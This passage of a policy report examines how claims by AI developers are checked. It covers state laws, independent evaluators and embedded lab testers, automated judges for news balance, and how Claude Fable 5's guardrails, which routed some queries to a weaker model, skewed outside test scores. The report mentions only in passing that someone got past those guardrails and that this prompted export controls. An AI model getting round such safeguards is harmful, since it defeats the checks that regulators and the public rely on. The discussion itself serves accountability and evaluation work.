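| New York RAISE Act | Probably only if it concerns safety or the required documents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not directly, though auditors may come across claims about dangerous abilities |

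Anthropic's enzyme claim almost certainly falls outside the three state laws. The FTC or the SEC could in theory take an interest, but Anthropic published its evidence, and the disputed sentence about human involvement would be a weak basis for a case.

SB 53 does cover claims about dangerous capabilities. A company would risk a fine if it falsely said its model couldn't help anyone make a weapon or, in principle, if it invented a danger for publicity. The law covers statements like Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, although later tests suggest that the company had good grounds for that warning.

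The FTC and SEC have punished small companies for exaggeration, but this does not show that the punishments deter large ones. The new state laws are too recent to judge, and two of them have not taken effect. Leaving scientific claims out of regulation may be sensible, because Thomas Bloom corrected the Erdős posts within days and a regulator would have needed months.

### Who can test the claims independently?

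Outside testing has the best record of all these measures. It revealed the gap between the two versions of o3, and it confirmed half of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview but left the rest in doubt.

Government institutes have the advantage of having nothing to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute also has the staff to run tests that most universities couldn't, such as its simulated attack on a company network. But it relies on developers to volunteer early access, and a developer that dislikes the results could become less helpful.

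In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues report that the evaluators are to have "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation business. Disputes over what evaluators may publish have already begun.

Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, object that companies still control the terms of outside evaluation, which usually happens because a developer invites it or pays for it. Developers have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. An evaluator who finds that a launch claim is exaggerated may therefore be unable to say so until after the launch, if at all. This control also limits what readers can check. METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, for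 example, could include almost none of the relevant data.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts. Their employer, Forum AI, builds evaluations, so it would benefit if people agreed. The argument is sound about credibility, but it doesn't show that companies' own scores are inaccurate. Epoch AI's scores for eight leading models closely matched the published ones. The comparison with accounting also only partly supports the argument, because public companies choose and pay their auditors too. Audits are valuable because the law requires them, auditors must publish an opinion, and a regulator can punish auditors for a careless one.

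AI evaluators have almost none of this yet. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. A bill in Congress would require large developers to undergo catastrophic-risk assessments every six months.

Kalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting each finding to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, and listing what the evaluator left out. Launch announcements would benefit from the same rule, because a company could use the phrase "independently evaluated" to suggest that outsiders had confirmed the whole system card when they had tested only one risk.

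Outside testers may also be able to check some claims that have no agreed test, such as the claim that a chatbot gives balanced accounts of the news. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts write standards for judging balance and trained automated judges to apply them. The automated judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on neutrality. The researchers keep their test questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them, and have so far validated the method only on news.

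It's too early to say whether embedded evaluators make announcements more accurate. Researchers could find out by scoring the two companies' announcements from before and after September 2026 and comparing them with those of laboratories that made no such commitment.

#### The trouble with testing Claude Fable 5

Public access doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Testers complained that Claude Fable 5's guardrails, which passed some requests to a weaker model, distorted their results. Anthropic had announced the guardrails, but testers also need to know which answers they affected.

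Suppose the strong model would solve 80% of a test and the weaker one 50%, and the guardrails divert a random 30% of the questions to the weaker model. The tester would measure a score of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. That is the right figure for a customer who wants to know what the product can do, but it is too low for a regulator who wants to know what the model could do if someone got past the guardrails. According to Techdirt, such a bypass led the government to impose its export controls, and nobody outside could repeat the tests while the model was switched off.

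A company could solve most of this by labelling every answer with the model that produced it. Testers could then report one score for the product and another for the questions the strong model answered, and the company would not have to reveal how its guardrails work.
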